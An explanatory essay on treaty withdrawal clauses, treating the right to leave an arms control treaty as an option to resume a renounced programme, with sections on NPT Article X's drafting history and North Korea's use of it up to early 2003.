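# Treaty withdrawal clauses and the option to resume a renounced programme

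## What does a state keep when it can leave the treaty?

A withdrawal clause is the treaty article that lets a member leave lawfully and sets out how. Many arms control treaties have one, which makes their promises less final than they sound. The best-known case is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes. Under Article II, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article X allows any member to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must tell the other members and the UN Security Council three months ahead and name the events. Once it has withdrawn, the promise no longer binds it. North Korea announced such an exit in 2003, and members of Iran's parliament were debating one in November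 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

A state that joins the NPT therefore does not give up nuclear weapons permanently, and the sooner and more cheaply it could start again, the less it gives up. The same holds for any renounced programme, meaning a weapons or technology programme that a state has promised by treaty not to run. Both the state that signs and its treaty partners need to know how much it is giving up.

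### Withdrawal, breakout, suspension and expiry

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, defines withdrawal, also called denunciation, as a unilateral act by which a state ends its own membership of a treaty. A treaty with many parties normally continues for the rest after one leaves, but a treaty between two states ends for both. The notice period (N) is the time between announcing withdrawal and being legally free of the treaty. Helfer explains that the departing state keeps all its treaty obligations during this period, and remains answerable afterwards for any breach it committed before its exit took effect. Under Article 68 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 code that governs treaties between states, a state may revoke its notice at any time before the exit takes effect, so a government can announce that it is leaving, watch how others react,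 and then decide to stay.

Large military powers do leave arms control treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2023, according to *New START Expiry* from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI).

Breakout differs in law from withdrawal, though it may have the same result. A state breaks out when it resumes the programme in breach of the treaty while still a member. It gives no notice and usually tries to hide the work. The other members may then invoke the breach as a ground for suspending or ending the treaty, under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. A state can also break out in secret and withdraw once the work has produced results. The Iranian deputy Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani recommended something close to this in September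 2026. *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), published by the Egyptian news outlet فيتو (Veto), reported his view that Iran should leave the NPT only if it already possessed a nuclear weapon. Article II forbids a member to acquire one, so Iran would have breached the treaty before leaving it.

A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying out its obligations but remains a party. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian strategic warheads, but did not withdraw (The Moscow Times, 2026). Russia stopped sending the data and notifications that the treaty required. According to *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the United States judged this to be noncompliance, but its State Department saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, only a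 possible small excess during parts of 2024. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may suspend a treaty where the text allows it, where all the parties consent, or on a few other grounds, such as another party's material breach. Even when a suspension is lawful, the parties must refrain from acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption.

A treaty with a fixed term can expire without anyone deciding to end it. New START entered into force in February 2011 for ten years and allowed a single extension of five. It lapsed on 5 February 2026 without an agreement to prolong it, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *New START*, an article for the German broadcaster DW. Neither side had to give notice or accuse the other of anything to be free of the treaty. The NPT also had a fixed first term, of 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A member that wants to leave lawfully now has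 to use Article X or persuade all the others to consent.

### A call option on a programme

In finance, a call option is a contract that gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price up to a set date. The fixed price is called the strike price or exercise price, and using the right is called exercising the option. In an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) *Investor Bulletin*, an investor pays a premium of $2.20 a share for the right to buy a stock at $70 until a date in December. If the stock rises to $80, the investor can still buy it for $70. If it is at $65 on the last day, the investor lets the option lapse and loses the premium.

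A real option is the same kind of right over a real investment, such as a firm's right to build a plant later without having to. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, the economist Robert Pindyck (1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building today yields an expected net gain of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, it gets a factory worth $1,650 for $800 in the good case and spends nothing in the bad case. The expected gain in today's money is then $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86.

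Much of an option's value comes from uncertainty about the future. A government may have no present use for a nuclear weapon and still care a great deal about being able to build one if a neighbour does. The right to resume its programme is valuable to that government from the day it signs the treaty, even if it never exercises that right.

Carried over to a treaty, the parts of the option line up as follows.

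| Call option on a stock | Right to leave a treaty and resume |
|---|---|
| The stock | The renounced programme |
| Strike price | The cost of rebuilding, plus the exit cost |
| Delivery of the stock | A working programme, after notice and rebuilding |
| Expiry date | Often none, though the ability to rebuild may decay |
| A seller who must deliver at the agreed price | Nobody |

The resumption lag, L, is the time from a state's decision to leave the treaty until its programme works again. It depends on the notice period, N, and the rebuilding time, R, which is the time needed to get the programme working once work on it starts. If the treaty lets a state rebuild during its notice period, L is the longer of N and R. If it does not, L is their sum. With three months' notice and twelve months of rebuilding, the lag is twelve months if the two may overlap, so notice adds nothing, and fifteen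 if they may not. For a state that could rebuild in one month, the lag is three months with overlap and four without, and nearly all of it comes from the notice clause. A state that breaks out without giving notice waits only for R, which is a large part of the temptation to do so.

The exit cost, X, is what a state loses by leaving, apart from the cost of rebuilding. It can include sanctions, lost benefits, damage to the state's reputation and the risk of attack. The state may suffer some of these losses before it leaves. According to فيتو, Ardestani warned that merely announcing a withdrawal, or discussing one in parliament, could impose additional costs on Iran. A state that gives notice and then revokes it might still incur them.

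The comparison with a stock option is weakest on price. The seller of the investor's call must hand over the stock at $70, whatever it is worth by then. A departing state has no such guarantee, because other members can make leaving more damaging once they learn of its plans, and the notice period gives them time to do it.

The retained option is the right and the practical ability to leave the treaty and resume the programme. The surrendered value is the value of being free to run the programme, minus the value of the retained option. The same subtraction can be done with the SEC's figures, in which the right to buy a stock at a strike price of $70 trades at $10.20 when the stock stands at $80. An owner who swapped the stock for that option would give up $69.80. The owner would give up almost nothing if the strike price were a few cents, and almost the whole value of the stock if it were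 $500. Similarly, two states can sign the same treaty and give up very different amounts, because leaving would be harder for one than for the other.

### The clause and the means to use it

Suppose a state stops its programme on the day it signs a treaty but keeps the laboratories staffed, the equipment working and the material in storage. Suppose also that the treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal and that nobody punishes a member for leaving. The state then loses very little by signing, roughly the harm that a three-month delay in resuming the programme could do it at a bad moment.

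Suppose a state scraps its programme's equipment, gives up the material and lets its specialists move into other work. The withdrawal clause still lets it leave the treaty in three months, but it would then have nothing to resume, so it has given up almost the full value of its earlier freedom. A country that never had a programme also has little to resume, but its freedom to run one was worth less to begin with, because it would have had to build from nothing whatever the law allowed. A state whose option to resume is nearly worthless has therefore not necessarily sacrificed much.

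These cases show why it helps to separate the legal option to resume a programme from the physical one. The legal option is the withdrawal clause, and the physical option is the people, material, equipment and knowledge with which a state could restart. Pindyck finds a similar mixture in business, where a firm's opportunity to invest may come from a patent or from technological knowledge built up over years. A patent is of little use to a firm that cannot make the product, and a firm keeps its know-how even when a patent prevents it from using it.

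The end of New START gives some idea of how much a state's physical ability to expand its forces can vary while its legal position stays the same. The treaty has not limited any American strategic forces since February 2026, but some of them would take much longer to enlarge than others. FAS estimates that crews could load bombs and cruise missiles onto bombers within days or weeks, because hundreds of these weapons are already stored at the bomber bases. Adding warheads across the submarine fleet would take many months, because each boat would have to return to port. Putting missiles back into 50 empty silos would probably take several years. New START limited each side to 700 deployed launchers and to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers together. Its negotiators set the second limit so that neither country could keep a large reserve for a quick expansion, and it worked for as long as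 the treaty was in force.

The NPT lets its members keep more of the physical means to build a weapon. Article IV affirms their right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and a civilian programme trains people and builds facilities that a weapons programme could later use. A member can lawfully hold much of this capacity while keeping its promise not to make a bomb. A member with no reactors or nuclear engineers has the same right to withdraw under Article X, but would be far less able to start a weapons programme after leaving.

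A state can also have the means to resume a programme but no lawful way to leave the treaty. Where a treaty has no clause on withdrawal or termination, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then the state must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to denounce a human rights treaty without such a clause, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could withdraw from the covenant, and by 2000 North Korea was filing reports under it again, as Helfer relates. If a weapons treaty likewise barred withdrawal, a capable state could still resume its programme, but unless every other party consented to its leaving, each step would be a breach that gave them legal grounds to respond.

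Proposals to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, raise the same questions. Developers create these systems by training, a very large calculation in which a model learns from data. The total amount of calculation is called training compute. Training runs on AI chips, processors designed for such calculations, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. An agreement could cap training compute, restrict the chips, or do both. A state that left would keep whatever chips, data centres, engineers and trained models the agreement had allowed it to have.

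## Why do treaties let members leave, and how much notice do they ask?

Negotiators can make a treaty easy or hard to leave. If they include no withdrawal clause, general treaty law applies, and it favours staying in. The main arms control treaties do have withdrawal clauses, which usually require only a few months' notice.

### When the treaty is silent

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. When North Korea tried to leave the human rights covenant, the UN Secretary-General concluded from this rule that it needed every other party's consent, and Denmark formally refused to give its consent, as Helfer relates.

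Article 56 presumes that states may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the rules for the UN's International Law Commission, proposed sorting such treaties by type. States could have left trade agreements and military alliances, but peace, boundary and disarmament treaties would have continued indefinitely. The drafters disagreed over the lists and settled on a general reference to the nature of the treaty. Waldock's list never became law, but it gives a fair idea of how lawyers might read a disarmament treaty that had no exit clause.

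Article 62 also lets a state leave a treaty, under strict conditions, if circumstances have changed fundamentally since it signed. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties that remain. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Communism had since collapsed in both countries and the project had become less profitable, but the court did not consider these changes sufficient. A government that had renounced a weapons programme would also struggle to meet the test if a neighbour began to arm, because states negotiate weapons treaties out of fear of exactly that and could hardly claim not to have foreseen it.

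A supreme-interests clause, such as the NPT's Article X, sets a much easier test because the departing state itself decides whether extraordinary events have jeopardized those interests. Helfer notes in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that most arms control agreements restrict withdrawal in this way, whereas the great majority of exit clauses in other fields don't require a state to give reasons.

States have also left organisations whose founding treaties had no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies had earlier left the World Health Organization. All of them returned within a few years and accepted the official fiction that they had only temporarily stopped taking part. Some lawyers take this as proof that the law forbids such withdrawals. Helfer suggests instead that barring withdrawal may not be the best way to make states cooperate.

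### Insurance and commitment

Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments sign treaties without knowing how their partners will behave or what new threats will appear, and those that worry about this will sign more readily if they know they can leave. Exit clauses should therefore lead more states to join and make members willing to accept deeper obligations. Helfer draws on the lawyer Richard Bilder, whose 1981 book *Managing the Risks of International Agreement* treated such clauses as tools for handling risk. Bilder pointed out that one tool can replace another, so a treaty with easy withdrawal or a short term needs fewer special safeguards.

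A lawful exit also gives a troubled government an alternative to cheating. This matters for weapons treaties because open withdrawal gives the other members a warning that a secret breakout does not.

However, the right to leave makes every member's promise less credible. A state may leave, or threaten to leave, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this will commit less to the treaty themselves. In a weapons treaty, a state that might otherwise scrap its equipment would keep it in storage if it expected its rival to leave. Easy exit would then encourage all members to keep the means of resuming their programmes, and each would have more reason to fear the others.

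Negotiators therefore want an exit that is hard enough to deter opportunists but easy enough that a government in real trouble leaves openly. In practice they have to guess at the right balance, though two formal models help explain what it depends on.

### A price for escape

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study escape clauses, which let a member suspend its duties for a time and then return. In their model, two countries have agreed to keep trade barriers low, and in each period each country either complies or raises its barriers. A country gains most by raising its barriers while the other complies, but both are worse off if both raise them than if both comply. Domestic firms' pressure for protection varies unpredictably, and so does the temptation to defect, B, which is what a government would gain in that period by raising its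 barriers.

Without an escape clause, a single defection ends cooperation for good. A government complies as long as B, its temptation to defect, is smaller than the value of the cooperation it would lose. Suppose a country gets P per period on average under cooperation and N when both defect, and values next period's gains at a fraction δ of today's. The lost cooperation is then worth δ(P − N)/(1 − δ). In an invented example where P − N is 10 and δ is 0.9, it is worth 90. A government will comply when B is at its normal level of 20, but if a crisis raises B to 150, the government will defect and end the agreement.

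With an escape clause, a government can stop complying temporarily at a cost k, after which the other side does not retaliate and both go back to complying. If k is 40, the government still complies in normal periods, because escaping would cost more than the 20 it would gain. In the crisis it uses the clause, gains 150 for the cost of 40, and returns. If k is 10, it would want to escape in normal periods too, and little cooperation would remain. If k is 200, it would never use the clause, so the crisis would end the agreement as before. Rosendorff and Milner define a threshold, K, at which a government is indifferent between bearing the cost to return and defecting for good. In this example K is roughly 90 if crises are rare. In an earlier stage of the model the countries bargain over k, and two identical countries choose the cost that gives them the most from the agreement, but never more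 than K.

Evidence from trade fits the prediction that states use escape clauses more often when doing so carries a smaller penalty. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation. Governments used that clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the anti-dumping rules, which did not require compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on.

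Helfer cites later research by Krzysztof Pelc, who found that compensation and retaliation came to play only a trivial role in GATT. Instead, members increasingly relied on requiring a country to show that its situation met certain criteria, and others could challenge its claim before the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement body. A supreme-interests clause also sets criteria of a sort, but no tribunal applies them.

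Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms control treaties generally let members withdraw but not suspend their obligations temporarily. They attribute this to domestic pressure to break such treaties, which they consider less volatile than pressure over trade. Another reason is that temporary suspension would be dangerous, since a state that spent a few years outside a nuclear ban might come back with a bomb, whereas a government that raises a tariff in a bad year can lower it again.

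The same reasoning still applies with the exit cost, X, in place of k. Members may leave over minor disputes if X is very low, but if it is very high, a government under severe pressure may prefer to break the treaty in secret, and the others would lose the warning that a notice period gives them. Trade negotiators can write k into their agreement, however, whereas much of X depends on how other states react at the time.

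### How much to promise when partners may leave

Richardson and Stähler (2019), in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, ask how deep an agreement between two countries should be if either can withdraw. They measure depth by λ, the weight each country must give to the other's welfare when setting policy. At λ = 0 each country considers only its own welfare, and at λ = 1 it gives both countries' welfare equal weight.

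The model has two periods. In the first, both countries know how much the policies matter to each of them. They agree on a λ that will apply in both periods, and one may pay the other to accept it. In the second, the stakes change unpredictably, and each country sees the new stakes before deciding whether to stay. If either leaves, both go back to pursuing their own interests.

A country leaves when the agreement requires it to do a lot for its partner and brings it little in return. Richardson and Stähler work out a case with specific formulas for costs and benefits. If the two countries are equally sensitive to each other's policies, these formulas imply that a country will leave once its partner's stake is more than √(2/λ) times its own, where λ is the depth of cooperation and equals 1 when cooperation is full. This threshold is about 1.4 under full cooperation and 2 at λ = 0.5, so the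 shallower agreement can survive a larger imbalance. The shallower agreement also keeps three-quarters of the joint gain that full cooperation would produce if neither country left.

Richardson and Stähler prove that if full cooperation would carry some risk of exit, countries do best with an agreement that is shallower than full cooperation but deep enough that a member might leave. Near full cooperation (λ = 1), a little more depth adds almost nothing to the joint gain but still makes exit more likely. At the depth where exit first becomes possible, a little more depth brings a real gain and hardly any risk. Sensible negotiators will therefore sign a treaty knowing that it may collapse. If they can set a different depth for each period, they choose full cooperation at first and a shallower agreement later.

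Richardson and Stähler's result and Helfer's expectation that exit rights permit deeper commitments could both be right, because they rest on different comparisons. Helfer compares a treaty that has an exit clause with one that lacks it, which cautious states might refuse to sign. Richardson and Stähler compare a world where states can leave with one where they cannot, and in their model states can leave because they are sovereign, regardless of the treaty's terms. Negotiators cannot prevent a sovereign state from leaving, but they can influence how long it takes and what the state loses by leaving.

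### What states agree to, and how often they leave

In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's published treaty series and found exit clauses in 60 per cent. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Helfer cautions that the result may have been affected by the sample, which consisted mostly of treaties between two parties. An earlier survey, of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971, had found exit clauses in nearly 90 per cent. Treaties that require notice usually set the period at six or twelve months.

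Koremenos and Nau also tested whether the terms suit the problem a treaty addresses. In an enforcement problem, each member gains by cheating while the others comply. In a commitment problem, a government fears that it or its successors will later be tempted away from a policy it now thinks right. According to Helfer's summary, treaties that dealt with enforcement problems tended to have longer notice periods, and those that dealt with commitment problems tended to have longer waiting periods, during which a new member cannot leave. That makes sense, because notice gives the other members time to respond, while a waiting period restricts the government itself.

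Investment treaties, which protect foreign investors from expropriation and unfair treatment, can bind a state for much longer than their notice periods. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) measured the effective commitment period of 2,536 of these treaties, meaning how long each would bind a state that ratified it one day and tried to leave the next. This period is the sum of the initial term, the notice period and the length of any sunset clause, which keeps protecting existing investments after a state has left. A treaty with an initial term of ten years, one year's notice and a ten-year sunset clause would bind a state for 21 years. The periods ranged from six months to 51 years.

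Only 3 per cent of the treaties let a state give notice at any time, and 49 per cent let it do so at any time after the initial term. Another 35 per cent allowed notice only during a set window and renewed automatically if the state missed it. Under a 2008 treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg Economic Union, a government that missed the window would be bound for another 20 years.

Huikuri and Shim argue that democracies prefer commitments they can leave easily, but will give up that freedom to bind a partner they do not trust. They treated the country with the larger economy as the main source of investment. From a regression on 1,287 treaties, they estimate that a fully democratic investor country had commitments about 2.7 years longer with a fully autocratic partner than with a fully democratic one. Autocratic investor countries made no clear distinction. The regression controls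 for many other differences between countries, but it can show only that distrust and long commitments are correlated.

It is harder to establish whether exit terms bring in more members. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, analysed which states signed which of 619 environmental agreements. About 34 per cent of the agreements required exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter required less, about 2 per cent required more, and some 36 per cent specified no notice period. Between 2004 and 2014, compared with agreements requiring exactly twelve months' notice, the odds that a state would sign were over ten times higher for agreements requiring more notice and some 80 per cent lower for those requiring less.

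On these figures, states seem to care more about keeping their partners in a treaty than about being able to leave quickly themselves. The evidence is thin, however, because two per cent of 619 is only about a dozen agreements. Between 1994 and 2004, long notice periods were also associated with fewer signatures. Peacock and colleagues also found that states preferred notice terms like those they had signed before. They suggest that officials may prefer what is familiar, in which case some notice periods reflect habit more than strategy.

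States seldom use the exits they negotiate. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member through withdrawal. Some withdrawals were routine, as when a state left an old labour convention because it had joined the revised version. Helfer also left out threats to withdraw and notices that a state took back before they took effect. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how often a state will leave a treaty that prevents it from doing something it badly wants to do.

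### Notice in weapons treaties

Most weapons treaties require less notice than the twelve months the Vienna Convention sets for treaties with no withdrawal clause. The NPT requires three months. The table gives the terms of five others, with the Paris Agreement on climate change for comparison.

| Treaty and article | When a member may give notice | Notice period | Must it give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
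| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article XIII | Any time | 3 months | Yes, extraordinary events |
| START I (1991), Article XVII | Any time | 6 months | Yes, extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article XVI | Any time | 90 days | Yes, extraordinary events |
| New START (2010), Article XIV | Any time | 3 months | Yes, extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Article 17 | Any time | 12 months, or longer during an armed conflict | Yes, extraordinary events |
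| Paris Agreement (2015), Article 28 | From 3 years after it takes effect for that member | 1 year | No |

These terms do not fit well with the pattern that Koremenos and Nau found. Arms control has a serious enforcement problem, since a state that cheats on a disarmed rival may gain a great deal, yet most of these notice periods are short. A likely reason is that governments will not accept a long wait when they think their survival may be at stake. They seem to have accepted the insurance argument, which leaves the other members with less warning.

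The usefulness of that warning depends on how long a state needs to rebuild. If a treaty forbids rebuilding during the notice period, raising the notice from three months to twelve would lengthen the resumption lag from 63 months to 72 for a state that needs five years to rebuild, and from four months to thirteen for a state that needs one month.

If a departing member of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is party to an armed conflict when its twelve months run out, the treaty continues to bind it until it is no longer party to one. Helfer notes a similar rule in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, under which a state that denounces them during a conflict remains bound at least until peace comes.

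In a weapons ban, this rule prevents lawful withdrawal when a government might want it most, so it reduces the value of the retained option by more than the same delay would in peacetime. A state that feared defeat could still rearm in breach of the treaty, and might be more tempted to do so because it could not tell when it would be free to leave. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so nobody knows whether the rule would restrain one.

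### The two American exits from the Paris Agreement

President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement had taken effect in November 2016, so the government had to wait until November 2019 to give notice and then another year for the exit to take effect. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Trump lost. President Biden rejoined soon after taking office, so the country was outside for only 107 days, as Huikuri and Shim recount.

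They conclude that the exit clause essentially muted the impact of the withdrawal. That is a fair conclusion about membership, but the clause constrained policy less. Each member sets its own emissions target, and the agreement does not legally oblige it to meet it, so the first Trump administration could abandon climate policies long before it was free to leave.

The second exit was much quicker. Trump ordered it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and the United States notified the UN a week later. The three-year waiting period runs from the date the agreement takes effect for each member, which for the United States was 19 February 2021, when it rejoined. The wait had therefore ended in February 2024, and only the one-year notice remained. The withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, with almost three years of Trump's term left.

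## What does NPT Article X allow, and how did North Korea use it?

Only North Korea has used the NPT's withdrawal clause. American and Soviet negotiators took most of the clause's wording from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and added two requirements. In January 2003 North Korea gave one day's notice instead of the required three months, and governments still have not agreed on whether it left the treaty.

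### The wording and where it came from

In 1963 the British and American delegations brought to Moscow a draft test ban treaty that listed the events that would justify withdrawal, including a breach by another party and a nuclear explosion by a country outside the treaty. According to *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005), Washington cared about the second because China, which nobody expected to join, might soon test a bomb, and some senators might then insist on a right to resume American testing. Bunn and Timerbaev had helped negotiate the NPT, one for each superpower.

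Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko wanted no wording that hinted at China. The delegations settled on "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which covered a Chinese test without mentioning one. They dropped a proposal to let a departing state call a conference of all parties to assess the situation.

Article X of the NPT opens by describing withdrawal as a right that a state has "in exercising its national sovereignty". This wording reflects a Soviet concern described by Nielsen and Simpson (2004) in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*. Soviet officials believed that every state could leave any treaty anyway, and feared that a withdrawal clause might seem to replace that freedom unless the clause mentioned it. The Americans insisted on having a clause, again with the Senate in mind. The article therefore affirms a sovereign right and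 then attaches conditions to it.

Nobody defined "extraordinary events", and this vagueness made it easier for West Germany and Italy, two of the states whose signatures mattered most, to join the treaty. Both were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons indefinitely when NATO might dissolve. The US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, mentioned the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds for leaving, and American officials also stressed breaches of the treaty by other members. Both countries could therefore sign in the belief that they would be free again if NATO collapsed, which is an example of the insurance argument for exit clauses.

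The event a state cites to withdraw under Article X need not be a surprise. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, points out that many negotiators regarded another member's breach as a good reason to leave, even though such a breach is foreseeable. Article X is broader here than the general rule on changed circumstances, which excludes changes that the parties foresaw. The event must relate to nuclear weapons, but Evans thinks a state could plausibly stretch this requirement to cover wider threats to its security.

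The clause also requires that the events "have jeopardized" the state's supreme interests. Brazil proposed letting a state leave over circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" those interests. Nigeria wanted to add cases where a neighbour's refusal to join threatened the regional balance of power, and later proposed adding any important development "likely to jeopardize" national interests. Neither country succeeded. On a strict reading, a member therefore cannot leave as a precaution against a threat that has not yet appeared, but much depends on who interprets the clause.

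The three-month notice period came from the test ban treaty, and Nielsen and Simpson found no notable objection to it in the record. The two additions, notice to the UN Security Council and a statement of the extraordinary events, were more contentious. Romania tried to delete the requirement for a statement, arguing that its content was a matter for the government concerned alone. Brazil objected that the Council existed to keep the peace and should have no role in the workings of a treaty.

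The American delegate replied in February 1968 that it would be important for the Council to discuss "a situation which could affect international peace and security". The Soviet delegate added in March that the other members should hear the reasons from the departing state itself, and that receiving them directly would help the Council do its job. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, similarly describe the three months as time for Council members to consult one another, learn more about the causes and consequences of the withdrawal, and negotiate a response.

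Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the NPT's negotiators were thinking of states that would leave because another member had cheated or a non-member had acted, and gave little thought to a member leaving without such provocation. The negotiators seem to have thought even less about a member leaving while under investigation for cheating, as North Korea did.

### Who judges the reasons?

Most academic lawyers hold that the departing state judges for itself whether the conditions for withdrawal exist. The text supports them because it calls withdrawal a right, makes it depend on whether the state "decides" that the conditions exist, and sets up no body to review the decision. Evans accepts one limit, the general duty to perform treaties in good faith, which would rule out withdrawing on a pretext. But Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, observes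 that the NPT has no mechanism for deciding whether a state has acted in good faith. The US government took a similar view in 2007, when it told other members that the treaty "conveys no power to stop withdrawal" even if the reasons were frivolous.

Bunn and Timerbaev disagree. They argue that the negotiators would not have required a statement of reasons, and had it sent to the Security Council, the one UN body that can impose sanctions, unless they expected someone to assess it. In their view, the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or prevent it if it would threaten the peace. They also quote Egypt's position in the negotiations that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power". Just Security's *How International Law Could Help Preserve Nonproliferation in East Asia* makes a more modest version of the argument, in which the Council checks only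 whether a state is acting in good faith.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. One is whether an exit is valid under the treaty, and the other is what the Council may do about it. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can give binding orders to any state that threatens the peace, NPT member or not. Even years after a lawful exit, it could order a former member not to build a bomb. The statements of 1968 fit this reading, because both superpowers spoke of informing the Council and neither claimed that the Council could declare an exit void. Nielsen and Simpson similarly conclude that the Council may review and judge the grounds for a withdrawal but cannot veto the withdrawal under the treaty.

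Under either view, the Security Council can restrain a withdrawing state only if at least nine of its fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members vetoes it. The right to withdraw is therefore more useful to a state that can count on a permanent member to veto such action.

### North Korea in the treaty, 1985 to 1994

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985 because it wanted nuclear power stations from the Soviet Union, which would supply them only to a member. North Korea's state news agency (KCNA 2003) and Western histories agree on this.

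By then North Korea had already acquired most of the means to make plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* lists trained scientists, domestic uranium and experience running nuclear facilities. A small reactor at the Yongbyon research centre began operating in the mid-1980s. It ran on natural uranium, so its fuel did not require enrichment, the difficult process of concentrating the kind of uranium that splits most easily. North Korea also began building two larger reactors and a reprocessing plant, where chemists could separate plutonium from used fuel.

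Joining the treaty obliged North Korea to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. A new member has eighteen months to conclude an inspection agreement, known as a safeguards agreement. North Korea took more than six years, citing the American nuclear weapons then in South Korea. It signed on 30 January 1992, after President George H. W. Bush had announced the withdrawal of such weapons, and the agreement took effect on 10 April.

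Inspections began in May and soon found discrepancies indicating that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to take samples at two waste sites, but North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency's board demanded a special inspection, which it had never done before.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. It cited two events as extraordinary, an American and South Korean military exercise called Team Spirit and the alleged bias of the inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev find both inadequate. The exercise was ordinary and had taken place many times, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. The treaty's three depositary governments, the United States, Britain and Russia, jointly questioned whether the events were extraordinary.

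The Security Council responded with Resolution 825, adopted on 11 May, which only called on North Korea to reconsider. In *NPT Withdrawal*, Bunn and Rhinelander write that four of the permanent members and most of the other members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and not make nuclear weapons, but China would not agree.

Talks with the United States achieved more. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the two governments issued a joint statement in which North Korea said it had decided to suspend it for "as long as it considers necessary". North Korea did not say it was revoking its notice. From then on it claimed a "unique status" under the treaty. It would let inspectors change the tapes and batteries in their monitoring equipment, to show that nobody had diverted nuclear material, but would not accept full inspections.

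In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from the Yongbyon reactor without inspectors present, which destroyed much of the evidence of how the reactor had been used. The United States seriously considered an attack. Former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June and helped restart negotiations, which produced the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994.

Under this agreement, North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant and promised to dismantle them eventually and stay in the NPT. In return, an American-led consortium would build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making plutonium for weapons, and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Full inspections would resume only after the consortium had delivered a significant part of the new reactors. The IAEA verified the freeze, and according to the International Peace Institute,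 North Korea produced no plutonium while it lasted.

### The exit and the bomb, 2002 to 2006

The consortium had planned to finish the new reactors by 2003 but began pouring concrete only in August 2002. In October the United States told North Korea it had evidence that the country had a secret programme to enrich uranium, which would give it a second route to a bomb. American officials said the North Koreans admitted to the programme, but North Korea later denied having admitted it. In November Washington decided to stop the oil shipments, and in December North Korea announced that it would reopen its frozen facilities.

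The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that North Korea expected to restart the reactor within one to two months and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. They left on 31 December, and on 6 January 2003 the IAEA's board adopted another resolution calling on North Korea to comply.

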